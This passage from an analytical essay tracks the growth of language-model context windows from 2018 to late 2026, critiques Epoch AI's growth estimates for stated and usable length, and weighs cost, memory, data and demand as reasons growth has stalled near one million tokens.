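| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
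| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |

Context windows grew about fourfold a year on average over the seven years from GPT-1 to Llama 4 Scout, but the growth was uneven. They doubled every year up to GPT-3, and the next doubling took two years. They then grew 20-fold in the ten months between Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fivefold in the ten months after that.

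The leading general models of late 2026 have all converged on context windows of about one million tokens. These models include OpenAI's newest, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and Google's, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with 1M-token context and Antigravity Orchestrator* (2026).

| Developer | Mid-2024 | June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 million (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 1 million (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.05 million (Gemini 4 Argon) |
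| OpenAI | 130,000 (GPT-4o) | 1 million (GPT-4.1) | 1.05 million (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 200,000 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 200,000 (Claude Opus 4) | 1 million (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| DeepSeek | 130,000 (DeepSeek-V2) | 130,000 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1 million (DeepSeek-V4) |

Three of the four developers increased their windows five- to eightfold in about two and a half years, or roughly twofold a year. Google, which was far ahead in 2024, halved its window but has since increased how much a model can write. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon can produce an answer of up to 1,048,576 tokens, although the input, reasoning and answer share a single window of that size. GPT-6.2 Astra is limited to 128,000 tokens per answer.

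Longer windows come from small companies. Refiant, a start-up founded in 2025, began selling its Protea models in July 2026 with windows of one, five and ten million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). *Pokee-Isaac 28B* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-million-token model for customers whose data may not leave their own machines. Subquadratic's Savant accepts four million tokens. Mirendil's Fern accepts ten million, but EconoTimes still listed access as coming soon in mid-November.

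In May, Subquadratic described a 12-million-token context window as a research result and named its product SubQ 1M-Preview (Dangel, *Introducing SubQ*, 2026), although SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026) reported the same day that developers would get access to the full 12 million tokens. Savant, which followed in December, has a window a third that size.

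### Demonstrations that did not become products

Laboratories have processed much longer inputs than their commercial models accept. Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with ten million tokens in 2024. Its researchers also built ATLAS, which adds a trainable memory module to a transformer-like model and can handle ten million tokens, according to *10 Million Tokens of Input Context*. Magic reached 100 million tokens in August 2024 with its LTM-2-mini model.

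Magic tested its LTM-2-mini model on HashHop, the company's own test of following chains of random strings. When the model wrote out each link, it recalled every string correctly with inputs of up to 32 million tokens, and 85 to 95% of them at 100 million. But Magic had trained the model on such strings. Magic also trained a prototype on code, which was several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models, and acknowledged that the prototype did not program well enough. The company said it was training a larger version.

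Refiant also reports an internal prototype with a window of 100 million tokens, but has not decided how to test or sell it. The longest demonstrated window has therefore been 100 million tokens since August 2024, and the longest in a released model has been ten million since April 2025.

### How Epoch AI measured the growth

Epoch AI's estimate of thirtyfold growth a year covers models released between May 2023 and June 2025. The calculation had three steps:

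1. Epoch AI took the window lengths of 123 models from Artificial Analysis and combined them with release dates from its own database.
2. It kept only models whose windows were among the ten longest at the time of their release.
3. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date.

The line accounts for 76% of the variation in the logarithms. Epoch AI refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, and 90% of the results lay between tenfold and fiftyfold growth a year.

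The second step probably makes the growth look faster than it was. The first ten models in the data qualify automatically, because there were not yet ten others to compare them with. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-70B therefore count among the models with the longest windows of mid-2023, although they accepted only 4,000 tokens and Claude 2 accepted 100,000. Including these short windows lowers the start of the line and makes it steeper.

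At the other end, the rule excludes models that would have flattened the fitted line. By early February 2025, ten models in the data had windows of at least one million tokens, so a new model with a one-million-token window no longer qualified. The fit therefore omits twelve later entries with windows of exactly that length, including GPT-4.1 and every version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout is the only later model it includes.

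The starting date matters just as much, because windows grew so quickly in mid-2023. A comparison between the longest window at the start and Llama 4 Scout's ten million gives these rates:

| Starting model | Window | Growth per year up to Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-M, May 2023 | 8,000 | 44-fold |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 32,000 | 24-fold |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | 100,000 | 14-fold |

Moving the start date by eight weeks cuts the estimated growth rate by two thirds. Resampling can't reveal this sensitivity because every resample comes from the same two years.

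### The estimate against the later record

The next table extends the growth over the twenty months from Llama 4 Scout's release in April 2025 to December 2026. It uses two starting points: Scout's ten-million-token window, and the one-million-token window that several general models already had in April 2025, which is a fairer test for such models.

| Growth per year | Growth in 20 months | From 10 million | From 1 million |
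|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 680-fold | 6.8 billion | 680 million |
| 30-fold | 290-fold | 2.9 billion | 290 million |
| 10-fold | 46-fold | 460 million | 46 million |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 62 million | 6 million |
| *Actual* | *None* | *10 million* | *About 1 million* |

Epoch AI's main estimate implies windows about 290 times longer than the longest found on the market, and even the low end of its range implies windows 46 times longer. An overlooked product with a somewhat longer window would not change this. Epoch AI described past growth without promising that it would continue, but it argued in its essay on very long contexts that even a fraction of that pace could soon have very large effects. Windows grew less than threefold, which is less than a tenth of the measured rate.

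### Usable length

Epoch AI's second estimate concerns usable length, measured at 80% accuracy. It used two tests: Fiction.liveBench, which asks about the content of stories, and the easiest version of MRCR, with only two similar passages. For each model and test, Epoch AI fitted the line

accuracy = a − b × log₁₀(input length)

and solved it for an accuracy of 80%, which gives a length of 10^((a − 80)/b). It then averaged the lengths from the two tests. Of the 56 models with any results, 26 had taken only one test. For these, Epoch AI predicted the missing length from the relationship between the two tests, although this relationship explained only 37% of the variation.

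According to Epoch AI, the length that top models could use grew more than 250-fold in nine months. The best model of September 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 6,855 tokens, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 876,930, which is 128 times as many. The other Gemini model released in September 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached only 76 tokens. Epoch AI's figure may come from comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the average of the two earlier models, which gives a ratio of 253.

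Most of the increase depends on one model. Without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best result is 141,892 tokens, from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the growth since September 2024 is 21-fold. Earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 122,505, then 13,643, then 25,747 tokens. The first two have the same version date, March 25, but their results differ by a factor of nine.

The results vary so much because, under this formula, small errors in accuracy cause large changes in the estimated length. If accuracy falls by five percentage points with each tenfold increase in length, an error of three points in the model's overall accuracy changes the estimated length fourfold. Fiction.liveBench also has no inputs longer than 192,000 tokens, so the best result is partly an extrapolation. Epoch AI's fit gives growth of 3,000-fold a year, with a range from 200-fold to 20,000-fold, and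 Epoch AI says the rate is hard to estimate precisely.

The choice of task matters even more. When the test used eight similar passages instead of two, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the length it reached on the combined measure.

Newer results suggest that usable length kept growing after stated windows stopped growing. In April 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored above 0.82 on the eight-passage version with up to 256,000 tokens, 32 times the length Gemini 2.5 Pro managed ten months earlier. DeepSeek ran its own test and may have used different settings, so the factor of 32 is rough.

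Other recent figures are harder to fit into one series. DeepSeek measured 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MRCR, while Dangel gives the same model 26.3 on MRCR v2 without stating the input length. Subquadratic's model scored 83 on MRCR v2 as a research version and 65.9 as a product. A series that mixed these figures could show growth or decline depending on which ones it included.

A model's stated context window can still be much longer than its usable length. Pokee AI's *10M tokens with real recall* reports that Pokee-Isaac scores 94.0 on RULER with ten million tokens but 0.368 on MRCR v2 with eight passages and one million tokens. The company also lists RULER scores of zero for five competitors, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, presumably because those models could not accept ten million tokens.

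### Cost and memory

No developer has explained why the leading models stayed at one million tokens, but Google held back the ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost.

Some companies still charge higher rates for long inputs. In March 2026, Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that Google charged more above 200,000 tokens on Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI charged more above 272,000 on GPT-5.4. OpenAI kept its threshold for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.18 and one of 273,000 costs $4.37.

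The expense is greatest for agents, which resend their context at every step. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached text, rereading alone would cost $1,000 over 500 steps with ten million tokens of context, compared with $50 with 500,000 tokens.

But compute and memory requirements can't be the whole explanation, since they have fallen sharply without making windows longer. DeepSeek stopped at one million tokens with V4-Pro, although by the operation counts given earlier, reading ten million would take about 10^19 operations, only about twice what Llama 3.1 405B needs for one million. The cache for ten million tokens would take up about 50 GB, less than the memory of a single H100.

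Memory could limit context windows even when computation costs little, because one user with a long context takes up memory that could serve many users with short ones. A shortage of memory chips would make this worse and could keep providers from offering longer windows.

Prices in 2026 give little sign of such an effect. Anthropic cut its price for reading cached tokens by 80% between June and November. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to write a cache that lasts 30 minutes on GPT-6.2 Astra and $20 for one that lasts 12 hours, so each additional hour of storage costs about 87 cents. The storage price is only weak evidence of how scarce fast memory is, because a provider can keep an idle cache on inexpensive disks and move it to fast memory only when a request arrives.

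Pokee-Isaac is a better argument against treating memory as a hard limit, at least for small models. Zhu and colleagues designed it to run on a customer's own hardware with a context of up to ten million tokens.

### Training data and slow experiments

The shortage of long training examples may also limit the growth of context windows. Most documents in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, have fewer than 2,000 tokens, according to Rickard. A ten-million-token training sequence would hold 5,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, or 100 novels, and nothing in the last novel would depend on the first.

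Some material does have real long-range connections, such as large codebases, a semester of lectures or a patient's medical history. But as Rickard points out, these consist of many separate files, so developers have to decide how to arrange them into one sequence. Despite the shortage, Subquadratic trained Savant on sequences of several million tokens.

Reinforcement learning has a different problem, because the developer has to wait for the model to finish each attempt at a task. Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis. At that speed, an attempt of one million tokens takes 2.7 hours, one of ten million takes 27 hours, and one of 100 million takes 11 days.

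Running many attempts at once produces more data but doesn't shorten the wait before the next experiment. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made this point on a podcast that Epoch AI quotes. He said experiments are much harder to repeat and improve when a model takes three hours to respond, and called this perhaps the strongest argument for slow progress in AI. Long tasks also give feedback less often. A research project may take months to show whether its direction was right, so a model needs many long attempts before one succeeds and it can learn from the result.

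This explanation applies mainly to agents that generate their own long histories. It applies less to reading documents, since Savant starts answering 45 seconds after receiving four million tokens. A developer could therefore offer a long window for reading well before it could train an agent to work over the same length.

### Whether customers want longer windows

Customers may have little use for more than a million tokens. In the Nvidia study, agents that searched files often did better than models that read everything, and they cost much less on long documents. OpenAI set the default for its coding agent at 500,000 tokens, although users could raise it to as much as one million. Google's reduction from two million tokens to one million also suggests that few customers were willing to pay for the second million.

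There is some evidence of unmet demand. Simons (2026) reported in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* that users had complained that Google's chat application did not provide the million tokens its paid plans advertise. Only a few users had complained, though, and their complaints don't show that they want ten million tokens. Refiant's founders say that customers are tired of waiting lists for long-context models, but they sell such a model.

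Subquadratic argues that people use search and summaries because attention takes so much computation. Search discards material before the model can determine whether it is relevant, and repeated reading in portions takes time. On this view, demand for long inputs is weak because of high prices and poor reliability, and would recover if prices fell and reliability improved. The Nvidia results count partly against this, because search raised accuracy as well as reducing computation. But the models tested were not good at using very long inputs, so the results can't show what customers would choose if models used them well.

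High cost and weak demand seem the most likely reasons that the leading models stayed at one million tokens. A lack of training data or slow experiments would not explain why Google gave up a longer window it already had. Those two difficulties more plausibly explain why models can accept more text than they can use. That gap may have reduced demand. After Llama 4 Scout, whose usable length was under 500 tokens, buyers had reason to stop assuming that a longer window was better.

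### What could start growth again

Attention that required less computation would remove part of the obstacle. If computation grew only in proportion to the length of the text, as Subquadratic claims for its models, filling a window ten times as long would take only ten times as much computation. In May, the company reported that its attention was 52 times as fast as a standard implementation while requiring 63% less computation. A 63% reduction alone would make attention only 2.7 times as fast, so the rest of the speedup must come from something other than the number of operations, unless the two figures refer to different lengths.

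Savant will test demand for long context windows. Subquadratic says the model costs about as much as large companies' smaller models, and less on long inputs. If customers regularly fill its four-million-token window, competitors will have a reason to extend their own. If most requests stay under a few hundred thousand tokens, price was probably not what kept customers from using longer inputs.

Storage designed for caches would help where many people reuse the same text. A storage system that delivers 10 GB a second would need 52 seconds to load Llama 3.1 405B's cache of a million tokens, not much less than the 77 seconds that 128 GPUs took to compute it. DeepSeek-V4's smaller cache for a million tokens would load in half a second. At that rate, the 300-person company's archive of 100 million tokens would load in about 50 seconds, if the model could work at that length.

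Fast memory is growing too. An Nvidia roadmap scheduled the Rubin Ultra NVL576, a system with 147 TB of GPU memory, for 2027. Before subtracting space for the model's weights, that memory could hold about 280 million tokens at Llama 3.1 405B's memory use per token, or 29 billion at DeepSeek-V4's. A machine this size could hold the company's archive even with Llama's older design, but it would be an expensive way to serve one company.

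Longer agent tasks may increase demand for longer context windows more than longer documents do. An agent that wrote without pause at Claude Fable 5.2's speed would produce 8.9 million tokens in a day, not counting the files and test results it read. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, which is consistent with Mirendil's description of ten million tokens as enough for days of work. Such agents also produce the long, connected records that web pages lack, and developers can train on those records. But agents can already work for days by compacting their context, so demand for longer windows depends on whether they work better than compaction.

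### Forecasts

After GPT-4 reached 128,000 tokens in November 2023, Rickard predicted that the longest windows would double about every two years. This was cautious, since OpenAI's windows had grown 250-fold in the previous five years, doubling every seven and a half months. At the predicted rate, 128,000 tokens would have grown to 362,000 in three years. OpenAI reached 1,050,000 in that time, doubling almost exactly once a year, and other companies reached ten million. The forecast was too low, but it was much closer than an extrapolation of Epoch AI's trend from 2025.

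The companies that sell long windows have been less precise about dates. Dangel wrote in May 2026 that applications would change fundamentally at 50 million tokens, but did not predict when windows would reach that length. Savant's window would have to be 12.5 times as long. Refiant announced in July that Protea was the first of three stages and that more would follow within three months, but did not promise a longer window.

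Epoch AI's essay considers a window of ten billion tokens and also gives no date. How soon windows could reach that length depends almost entirely on the growth rate. The next table starts from one million tokens in December 2026 and leaves out compression. The last column uses the length of all of arXiv as of late 2025, though arXiv will have grown by the time windows reach that length.

| Growth per year | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens | 45 billion tokens |
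|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023–2025 | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 4-fold, average from 2018 to 2025 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 2-fold, OpenAI's rate since late 2023 | 6.6 years | 13 years | 15 years |

Even the middle rate may be optimistic, given the last 20 months. At that rate, the company's one-year archive would fit in a leading model's window in early 2030. By then the company would have written more than three further years of text. At OpenAI's rate of one doubling a year, the archive would fit in summer 2033. A compression ratio of 10 would bring that date forward to spring 2030, if the compression preserved what the company needs.
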